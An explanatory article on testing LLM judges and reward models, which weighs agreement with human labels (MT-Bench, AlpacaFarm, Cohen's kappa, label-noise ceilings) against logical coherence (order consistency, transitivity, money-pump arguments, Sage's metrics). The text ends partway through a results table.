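# Human agreement and logical coherence as tests of LLM judges and reward models

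## What judges and reward models do, and two ways to test them

Developers of large language models (LLMs) need to know whether a model's answers are good. A program can check some answers, such as sums or code that comes with tests, but not advice, summaries, essays or most of what people ask a chatbot for. Humans can grade these, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert (2025) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that having a person compare two answers costs a dollar or more, while having a strong AI model do it costs less than a cent. So developers have handed much of the grading to other language models.

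A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to say which of two answers is better. A reward model also scores answers, but its scores serve as the training signal for another model. The two roles overlap, since a developer can turn a judge's verdicts into a reward. Researchers test either kind of model by comparing its verdicts with labels that people gave (human agreement) or by checking whether its verdicts are consistent with one another (coherence).

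### How a judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and describes two main set-ups. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers and returns "A", "B" or a tie. Either set-up can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics, where a judge may otherwise accept a wrong answer.

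The pairwise prompt from that work is still a common template. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The model must give a short explanation first, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Models may not follow these last instructions, and much of the research on judges checks whether they do.

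*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists yes/no questions ("Is the sentence supported by the article?"), multiple choice, and a four-option comparison that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". Its formal definition covers all these formats: the evaluation is whatever the model generates when given the material and a context, usually a prompt template. Verdicts can be incoherent because they are generated text, so anything that affects the generation can change them, including the wording of the question, the order of the answers, and the random draw by which the model picks its next word.

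Scoring takes one pass per candidate, while comparing every pair of *n* candidates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten candidates and 4,950 for a hundred. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

### What people use them for

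The most visible use of judges is to rank models. A tester gives the same prompts to several chatbots, has a judge compare their answers, and ranks the chatbots by their wins and losses. Developers also use judges to filter training data, scoring many candidate examples and keeping those above a threshold.

A third use is picking the best of several samples, which practitioners call best-of-*N*. A model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge or reward model grades them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest grade. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies this case with four candidates per prompt. Best-of-*N* differs from ranking because it depends only on how well the judge can tell apart the answers to one prompt. A judge can be poor at this even if it is good at telling which prompts tend to get good answers.

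Judges and reward models are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats many times, and judges can be used at several points in it. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these picks replace human comparisons as training data. Lambert recounts that, more recently, developers have given judges a rubric for each prompt, a checklist with items such as "includes exactly five artifacts", and used the judge's grade directly as the reward.

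Some of these uses require finer distinctions than others. When a tester ranks models, the answers often come from systems of quite unequal ability. When a developer picks among samples or trains on scores, all the answers come from one model and tend to be close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) build their test questions around this difference.

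### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even if they couldn't confidently give either one a score like 7.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the advantage of preference data is that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than direct scores. The comparisons may come from ordinary annotators, experts, another AI model, or a program that verifies the task.

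To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, *r*, and that the stronger answer usually but not always wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The formula gives 0.5 if the two strengths are equal, 0.73 if A leads by one point, and 0.95 if A leads by three. The result depends only on the difference, so strengths of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as strengths of 2 and 1. A reward model's raw score therefore means nothing by itself.

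To fit a reward model, the developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and its answer. For each comparison in the data, the model scores both the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected. The formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability of the annotator's choice, and the penalty (the "loss") is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

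The formula assumes that people's labels are noisy. When two answers have similar scores, it treats the label as nearly a coin toss, so a "wrong" label worsens the fit only slightly. A label that favors an answer with a much lower score worsens it a lot.

The other feature of this kind of reward model is that it gives each answer a single score. If the developer reads off preferences by comparing scores, the model can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nor can its verdict change with the order of the answers, because it scores each one separately. This coherence follows from the model's design and isn't evidence that the scores are any good. Suppose the training labels go in a circle, with equal numbers of comparisons favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. The best fit is three equal scores, which no longer show the contradiction in the labels but don't resolve it. Tests of coherence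 are therefore most useful for judges, especially those that compare answers in pairs.

### Testing against people

Human agreement is how often a judge's verdicts match human labels. In its simplest form, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call exact match, it is the share of items on which the two coincide. (More careful statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, subtract the matches that chance alone would produce.)

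But "human labels" can mean three things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three people compare two answers to a tax question. Answer X is short and correct, while answer Y is long, friendly and wrong about one figure. The first person checks the figure and picks X, but the other two pick Y because they like its tone.

An individual label is one person's choice, so here it is X or Y depending on whom the researcher asked. Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues built, collects individual labels by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. A majority label is the choice most people made when several labelled the same pair, and here it is Y. A curated label is one that a benchmark's makers fixed by design or by checking correctness, and here it is X. The labels in JudgeBench, a benchmark that Norman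 and colleagues use, record objective correctness rather than taste. Another benchmark, LLMBar, has a subset in which one answer is right and the benchmark's makers wrote the other to look appealing but be worse.

A judge that picks X agrees with one in three individual labels, disagrees with the majority label and matches the curated one. Whether it "agrees with humans" depends on which humans are meant and how their answers were combined, and more data can't settle the question until both are specified. Using individual labels also limits how much agreement is possible, because no judge can match two people who disagree with each other.

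### Testing a judge against itself

A judge is coherent if its verdicts are consistent with one another, whether or not people agree with them. Testing for coherence requires asking the judge more questions, but it doesn't require human labels. The idea is much older than language models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces it to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who checked the reliability of judges in paired-comparison experiments by counting "circular triads", in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

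Coherence here has four parts. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) formally define the first three, under slightly different names, and turn each into a score between 0 and 1.

- *Order consistency* means that the verdict on a pair stays the same when the two answers swap places. A judge fails if it picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. (Other names are commutativity and absence of position bias.)
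- *Transitivity* means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it picks C over A instead, the three verdicts form a preference cycle, which no ranking can satisfy.
- *Negation consistency* concerns the opposite question. Having named A as the better answer, the judge should name B when someone asks which is worse.
- *Repeat stability* means that the judge gives the same verdict when it gets the identical question again: A the first time, A the tenth time.

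A judge can do well on one of the four and badly on another. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeat stability but zero order consistency. The same failure can also have different causes. A verdict may flip when the answers are swapped because the judge favors one position, or because the answers are so close that its verdict is partly random. A simple count of flips doesn't distinguish between these causes.

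Repeat stability can also be misleading. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and people who run judges commonly set it to zero to get steadier ratings. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) warns that "fixed randomness" of this general kind creates a false sense of reliability, because a single output doesn't show how much the verdict would otherwise vary. It proposes repeating the evaluation with different random seeds and checking how well the runs agree.

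### A three-answer example

Suppose that people rank three answers A over B over C, and that two judges compare the same three pairs.

| Pair | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B |
| B and C | B | B | C |
| A and C | A | C | C |

Judge 1 matches two of the three human labels, but its verdicts form a cycle. Judge 2 ranks C over B over A, which is transitive but matches none of the labels. Judge 1 therefore does better on human agreement and worse on coherence.

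A judge that matched all three labels would have to be transitive, because the labels are. Lower agreement doesn't reveal much about whether a judge is transitive. A judge can match exactly two of these labels in three ways. Two are proper rankings (B over A over C, and A over C over B), and the third is Judge 1's cycle.

Flipping any one of Judge 1's verdicts breaks the cycle, and all three repairs make the judge equally coherent. Flipping the verdict on A and C makes it match all three labels, but flipping either of the others makes it match only one. Nothing in the judge's own verdicts shows which repair is right.

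A bad judge can pass both tests if the set-up is careless. If the answers in each of these pairs are shown in alphabetical order, the judge that always picks the first answer chooses A, B and A, which fully agrees with the human choices and contains no cycle. If the order within each pair is reversed, it agrees with none of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

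### Three positions

The choice of test matters because developers select judges by their test results, and the example shows that two sensible tests can rank the same two judges in opposite order. It matters more in training, because the algorithm pushes the new model towards whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, observe that researchers typically treat inconsistency and disagreement with humans as distinct problems. Researchers take three positions on how much agreement and coherence matter. One puts agreement first because the judge stands in for people, and Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "the gold standard" for assessing human preferences. Another puts coherence first. Feng and colleagues hold that human labels are too noisy and biased to serve as the standard, and they test judges without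 any. The third holds that coherence is necessary, because a judge that contradicts itself can't be trusted, but not sufficient, because a consistent judge may still be wrong every time. Norman and colleagues argue this for repeat stability in particular.

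## The case for agreement with people

People who put agreement first reason that a judge is a substitute for a person, or a "surrogate for humans", as Zheng and colleagues call it. The obvious test is then whether it gives the verdicts that the people it replaces would have given.

Coherence can't show whether a judge's preferences match what people want, because a judge can be coherent about anything. A judge that always preferred the answer with more exclamation marks would ignore the order of the answers, never produce a preference cycle and give the same verdict every time. Only a comparison with what people want would show why it is useless.

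The argument also applies to training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator for studying how models learn from feedback. It defines the goal of such training as producing answers that score highly on an "unobserved human reward function", which stands for whatever people value in an answer. Nobody can inspect this function, so developers estimate it with a reward model.

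If people set the goal, people should decide whether training reached it. Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers compare a small model's answers with those of a fixed older model. The small model won 44% of comparisons before reinforcement learning and 55% after training on human preferences. It won 50% when the training preferences came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which labeled much more consistently than the crowdworkers. So the more consistent labels produced a model that people preferred less often, though the gap was only five points and the labels were far cheaper. A third version, trained on simulated labels with noise added to imitate human variability, won just 43%. Serious defenders of agreement therefore want a judge to recover the preference behind people's labels without reproducing their random slips.

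### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Researchers have validated judges by their agreement with people since 2023. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the standard tests at the time, mostly questions with short checkable answers, could barely distinguish raw language models from the chatbots built on them, although users strongly preferred the chatbots. In response, they introduced two sources of human preferences.

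MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The researchers sampled another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site.

Agreement here is the chance that two randomly chosen voters, such as GPT-4 and one person, or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. This is agreement with individual labels. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first part of each question.

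| Who is compared | Ties included (chance: 33%) | Ties dropped (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% |

The well-known result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, comes from the right-hand column. The treatment of ties matters a great deal. In the left-hand column, a tie is a third possible verdict, and the researchers also record a tie when a judge's verdict changes after the answers swap places. They exclude all of these cases from the right-hand column.

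A verdict that changes when the two answers are swapped counts as a tie, so dropping ties favors judges that contradict themselves often. On the Arena data, it leaves 63% of the comparisons for GPT-4 but only about half for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The three then look almost equally good, because the weaker two are not scored on the pairs where they contradicted themselves. The best-known evidence for agreement with people therefore already uses order consistency as a filter.

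A judge that tends to side with the majority will agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, does not show that it judges better than a person does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

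Agreement also depends on which chatbots are compared. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for pairs of chatbots similar in quality to nearly 100% for very unequal pairs, so a tester can raise the figure by including weaker chatbots.

### How to measure agreement

Raw match rates are hard to compare with one another, since 66% means more with three options than with two. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance a judge achieves:

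κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench when ties are excluded. If each of the two answers wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. When ties are included, agreement is 66% and chance agreement is 33%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. The whole difference comes from how the researcher treats ties.

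Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose annotators mark 90% of a chatbot's replies as acceptable. A judge that marks every reply as acceptable matches 90% of their labels, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is zero.

Two common measures related to kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also account for distance on a scale, so that giving a 4 where people gave a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than giving a 1. On all of these measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that the raters agree less than they would by chance.

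Someone who only wants to rank chatbots may not care about individual verdicts. They can rank the chatbots once by the judge's verdicts and once by people's, then compute the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) does this with Chatbot Arena, treating visitors' votes as the ground truth for a set of judges.

Rank correlation can be very high even when item-by-item agreement is mediocre. Dubois and colleagues' simulated annotators matched only 65% of majority labels, yet the ranking of systems in their simulator correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. If a judge gets a random quarter of its verdicts wrong, a chatbot that deserves to win 60% of the time wins 55%, and one that deserves 40% wins 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 but their order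 stays the same. Mistakes that always favor the same kind of answer don't cancel, however many comparisons the tester adds. Averaging also doesn't help in best-of-*N*, where the judge has to pick a single answer to each prompt.

### The ceiling that noisy labels impose

If people's labels contain mistakes, even a perfect judge will disagree with some of them. A simple model shows how many. Suppose every pair of answers has one underlying correct label, and each annotator reports it with probability *p*. Two annotators agree if both are right, which happens *p*² of the time, or if both are wrong, which happens (1 − *p*)² of the time:

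agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If an individual annotator is right with probability *p*, a judge that always gave the correct label would score *p*, because it would match the annotator exactly when the annotator was right.

On MT-Bench, two people agree 81% of the time, excluding ties. Solving the equation gives *p* ≈ 0.89, so a judge that doesn't share the annotators' mistakes can match at most about 89% of these labels on average. GPT-4 was already close to that limit in 2023, at 85%, which may be why Norman and colleagues still found match rates of only 79–85% for judges released up to April 2026.

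Feng and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm's 66% agreement as evidence that annotators often disagree. Dubois and colleagues measured that figure by comparing one annotator with the majority vote of three others, and a majority is right more often than one person. Accounting for this gives *p* ≈ 0.74, so a perfect judge would match about 74% of individual labels and 83% of majority labels. The equation above assumes a comparison between two individuals, so it would overestimate *p* at about 0.78.

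AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with the majority 65% of the time, about as often as a human did, but a perfect judge would have scored some 18 points higher. "As good as a human" therefore means roughly as error-prone as a single crowdworker in AlpacaFarm, whereas on MT-Bench it means close to the highest agreement a judge could reach.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on judging how similar stories are, applies this kind of reasoning to its own labels. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. After correcting for annotators' preference for one position, the organizers estimate that each annotator was right 78% of the time. The organizers had kept only items on which language models disagreed, so these were probably harder than average.

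The calculation makes three strong assumptions. The first is that all pairs are equally difficult. When they aren't, the true ceiling is lower. Suppose everyone gets half the pairs right and guesses on the other half. Two annotators then agree 75% of the time, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but a perfect judge would match only 75% of the labels. The second assumption is that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often without being more accurate, and a judge that makes those mistakes too can score above the calculated ceiling. The third is that each pair has a correct label, which may not be true when people simply have different tastes.

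### Training judges to copy annotators

A developer who takes human labels as the standard can train a judge on them as well as test it against them. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) does this with a very simple method. The data come from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three annotators rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the judge is trained to predict the average of their ratings, rounded to a whole number.

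The method, soft prompt tuning, leaves the language model unchanged. A prompt normally reaches the model as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. The researchers put 32 extra vectors, which correspond to no words, in front of these and adjusted only the extra vectors to bring the model's scores closer to the annotators'. They trained a separate set for each combination of four open models and the three qualities, using 9,615 rated replies, and tested the results on another 1,941.

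Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose in all twelve cases. The best judge, built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, beat both commercial models used for comparison, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. It did about as well when the researchers removed the written instructions and left only the learned vectors, so it must have learned the rating task from the examples. The toxicity judges also improved on a different dataset of 940 short texts, where the best one reached an alpha of 0.62.

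Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The smallest Qwen model's alpha on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74, but before training it gave nearly everything the lowest scores. Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 because it partly read the toxicity scale backwards, and merely reversing its scores would have raised its alpha to 0.39. As in the exclamation-mark problem, reversing the scale doesn't change a judge's consistency. Giving the larger Qwen model the full guidelines that the human annotators had used raised its alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. Janusko and colleagues also tried two ways of initializing the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results. Still, the trained vectors beat the full guidelines for every model and quality.

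Janusko and colleagues say they can't separate what the vectors encode about the task from what they encode about these annotators' habits. This hardly matters to someone who trusts the annotators, but it is the main problem for a critic, because a judge trained this way also learns the annotators' mistakes.

### What annotators get wrong

Feng and colleagues criticize human agreement as a test, arguing that annotators overlook small errors in long, complicated answers and favor answers that confirm their own false beliefs. Critics sometimes add that annotators favor answers that merely sound confident. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work for the effect of annotators' beliefs and did not test it themselves, so it is unclear how often this effect determines a label.

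There is better evidence that annotators don't have time to check much. In a study by Feng and colleagues, 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of unequal ability, and 10.4 minutes to compare two from the same model. According to the AlpacaFarm guidelines for crowdworkers, a comparison would usually take no more than a minute. The MT-Bench labelers earned $20 for 20 questions, which Zheng and colleagues put at about $35 an hour, which implies less than two minutes per question. The tasks differ, but not by enough for a one-minute comparison to seem careful.

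Style also influences people's choices. In AlpacaFarm, annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. A longer answer may be better, so these figures don't prove bias. But the model's answers more than doubled in length after it was trained on human preferences, and Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear that the answers became more accurate.

In one comparison, Dubois and colleagues partly sided with their simulated annotators against the people these were meant to imitate, which is awkward for anyone who treats human votes as final. The crowdworkers preferred the small model trained on human feedback to ChatGPT, while the simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT by a wide margin. The researchers don't count this as a serious failure of the simulator, because they wouldn't expect such a small model to be much better than ChatGPT. They suspect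 that people were reacting to length, since ChatGPT had been told to keep its answers short.

### Getting better labels

Defenders of human agreement can accept all of this and reply that it shows the need for better labels. Labels from hurried annotators are a poor measure of what people want, but people can still be the standard for testing judges and reward models.

One remedy is to use experts. MT-Bench used graduate students, showed them reference solutions for some questions, and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. When a labeler disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This could mean that many first votes were careless or that GPT-4 is persuasive, and the experiment can't show which.

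Choosing experts also means deciding whose judgment counts. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a qualifying test and kept the 16 who agreed most with labels from five student authors, so their human standard partly reflects those students' preferences.

Another remedy is to collect several labels for each item. If each annotator is right 78% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 88% of the time and a majority of five 93%. But voting only removes mistakes that annotators don't share. When most annotators make the same mistake, more votes make the wrong label look more certain. For example, if most people miss a fluent error and each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

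Discussion can also raise agreement between annotators. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three PhD students labeled 43 suggestions for improving websites. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after a debate in which they changed nine labels. Discussion lets one person point out an error that the others missed, but it also lets a confident person win the others over, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the labels became more accurate.

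Using curated labels, such as those in *JudgeBench* (2024), best addresses the worry about missed errors. In the original tests, GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 57% of the time when prompted to work out its own answer first, barely better than guessing. By 2026 the best judge that Norman and colleagues tested matched 96% of the labels on JudgeBench and 85% on MT-Bench. That gap is about what one would expect if noisy votes were lowering the MT-Bench figure.

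However, this remedy gives up part of the original argument, because a judge that matches curated labels agrees with the facts and not necessarily with people. Checking also works best for questions with a definite answer, which need a judge least. For other questions, a label can often be checked only against the opinions of more people, or of people who take more time.

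## The case for coherence

People who put coherence first accept these criticisms of human labels. They count the contradictions in a judge's verdicts, which requires no labels, rather than trying to repair the labels.

Testing a judge for coherence is far cheaper than collecting human labels. Feng and colleagues built a coherence benchmark called Sage, with an easy tier and a hard tier. Testing one judge on one tier requires 19,500 verdicts, which they estimate takes under an hour and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive commercial model. They estimate that human labels on the same scale would cost about $82,000. At the 10.4 minutes per comparison they measured on the hard tier, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 20 months to produce those labels.

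Human labels can also be too noisy to test a judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three annotators rated how comprehensive the models' legal reasoning was. Their agreement had an alpha of 0.09, where 0 is chance. Three LLM judges agreed with one another more (0.41) but correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33), and the study warns against simply replacing people with judges. But labels this noisy are weak evidence about a judge. If single ratings are that unreliable, the standard formula gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.23, so even a judge that scored every case correctly would correlate with the average at only about 0.48.

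### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B twice, once in each order, and picks whichever comes first both times. If A is better, the verdict for B is wrong, and if B is better, the verdict for A is wrong. If they are equally good, both verdicts are wrong. So the tester knows that the judge made a mistake without knowing anything about the answers.

If the correct order is a ranking, a preference cycle also proves that at least one verdict is wrong, because no ranking can satisfy every verdict in the cycle. The cycle alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

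These mistakes can make up much of a judge's total error. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well judges predict which code developers prefer. Sensitivity to order caused an accuracy gap of 8–24% for general-purpose judges and 10–45% for judges fine-tuned for the job. Reward models had no such gap, as their design implies.

Contradictions also let irrelevant details decide the result. Suppose a developer picks the best of three answers by having the judge compare two of them and then compare the winner with the third. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the answer left out of the first comparison always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines which answer the developer picks.

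Faster ranking methods depend on transitivity even more. A standard sorting algorithm can rank a hundred answers with fewer than 600 comparisons, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. It skips the rest by inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. With an intransitive judge, that inference can be wrong, and the algorithm never makes the comparison that would reveal the error.

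### The money-pump argument

Rational choice theory concerns what any reasonable set of preferences must look like, whatever they are about. Theorists usually treat transitivity as a minimum requirement, and the best-known defense of it is the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the argument with a job offer in 1955.

An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. They would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because it pays a lot more, so they pay the dean $20 to switch. They then pay another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which they prefer because it is more prestigious for slightly less money. For the same reason, they prefer the full professorship to the associate one, and pay a third $20 to switch back. They now have their original offer and are $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

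An obvious objection is that someone who saw this coming would stop trading. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple version and responds with a different sequence of offers. Applied to the dean, it works like this:

1. The dean offers to end the bargaining at once. For a fee, the academic keeps the full professorship.
2. If the academic declines, the dean offers the associate professorship.
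3. If the academic declines again, the dean offers the assistant professorship.

Someone who declined all three offers would keep the full professorship for free. But the academic knows that they would accept the assistant professorship at step 3, because they prefer it to the full professorship. Declining at step 2 would therefore leave them as an assistant professor, so they would accept the associate professorship instead. Declining at step 1 would then leave them as an associate professor, and they would rather pay a small fee to be a full professor. So they pay for a post they could have kept for free, even though they foresee every later offer.

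Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both steps of the money pump argument: that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and that this makes them irrational. He adds that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C violates transitivity without having such a cycle. The classic argument therefore doesn't justify counting every violation of transitivity against a judge that can declare ties.

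The argument applies to judges only by analogy, because they own nothing that a dean could take. But a developer who relies on a judge can end up in a similar position. Suppose the developer replaces their chatbot whenever the judge prefers a new version's answers. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, version C can replace A, B can replace C, and A can replace B. Each change looks like an improvement, but after paying for three rounds of work, the developer is back to version A.

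In another of Gustafsson's examples, choices that each seem sensible form a cycle because the reason for choosing changes from pair to pair. Someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and in those cases they choose less sugar for their health. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they like the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

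Feng and colleagues think judges do something similar, applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They call this "situational preference". Consistent with this explanation, they found that judges contradicted themselves somewhat less often when they had to write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair.

### Pass rates for transitivity, order and negation

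To measure transitivity, Liu and colleagues represent each verdict as an arrow between two items. They take up to 1,000 random subsets of *K* items and report the share in which the arrows never form a loop. A score of 1 means that they found no loops in the subsets they sampled.

The score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random judge would do. If ties aren't allowed, each of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs has two possible verdicts, so there are 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2) possible patterns of verdicts, of which *K*! (that is, *K* × (*K* − 1) × … × 1) are rankings.

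| Items | Pairs | Possible patterns | Rankings | Random judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

Liu and colleagues mistakenly give the number of patterns as 2^*K*. For five items that would be 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 rankings the patterns should include. The mistake doesn't affect their scores, which they compute by looking for loops directly, but it obscures how much harder the test gets as *K* grows. A score of 80% would be barely better than chance for three items and far above chance for five.

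The other two scores are simpler. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same item in both orders. For negation consistency, the researchers ask the opposite question about each pair, in both orders, and count how often the judge gives the opposite answer. A random judge would score about 50% on both.

The three scores can differ a lot for the same judge. When Mistral-7B compared news summaries by how well their sentences fit together, it passed the five-item transitivity test 95% of the time. But its order consistency was only 60%, and its negation consistency was 51%, about what random answers would give. A strong preference for one position could explain part of this pattern, because a judge that mostly picks the first answer produces few cycles when the answers always appear in the same order. DeepSeek-chat-v2 did better overall, with 93% for transitivity,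 73% for order consistency and 85% for negation consistency.

Liu and colleagues also sampled ten verdicts for each comparison and found that judges with more stable verdicts were more transitive. This suggests that some cycles arise by chance, because a judge whose verdict on a close pair varies from one run to the next will sometimes produce a cycle.

### Sage's two measures

Sage presents every pair of answers to the judge in both orders and allows it to answer "A", "B" or "tie". Sage then computes two numbers for each question, and lower is better for both.

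Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match. It also counts as a mismatch if a judge picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other.

Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It covers cycles as well as order flips.

The table below shows both measures for two judges and three answers. Judge 1 is the judge from the earlier three-answer example whose preferences formed a cycle, now shown each pair of answers in both orders, and Judge 3 is new.

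| Shown first, second | Judge 1 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A |
| B, A | A | B |
| B, C | B | B |
| C, B | B | B |
| A, C | C | A |
| C, A | C | A |
| **IPI** | 0 of 3 pairs = 0 | 1 of 3 pairs = 0.33 |
| **TOV** | 2 | 1 |

Judge 1 picks the same answer from each pair when the answers swap places, so its IPI is 0. Reversing any one pair breaks its cycle, but that now requires changing two verdicts, one for each order. Judge 3 gives conflicting verdicts on A and B, but changing the second is enough to produce the ranking A over B over C.

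Every pair that fails the order test requires at least one change, so TOV is at least the number of such pairs. Sage uses six answers per question, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI.

### What Sage found

Sage has 650 questions, drawn from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The RewardBench 2 questions cover factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. Each question has six answers. In the easy tier, six models of very unequal ability wrote one answer each, so judging them resembles ranking chatbots. In the hard tier, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so judging them resembles best-of-*N* selection or training.

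Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges, all released in 2025 or earlier:

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 2.45 | 6.44 |
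| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 2.09 | 6.57 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 2.38 | 7.45 |
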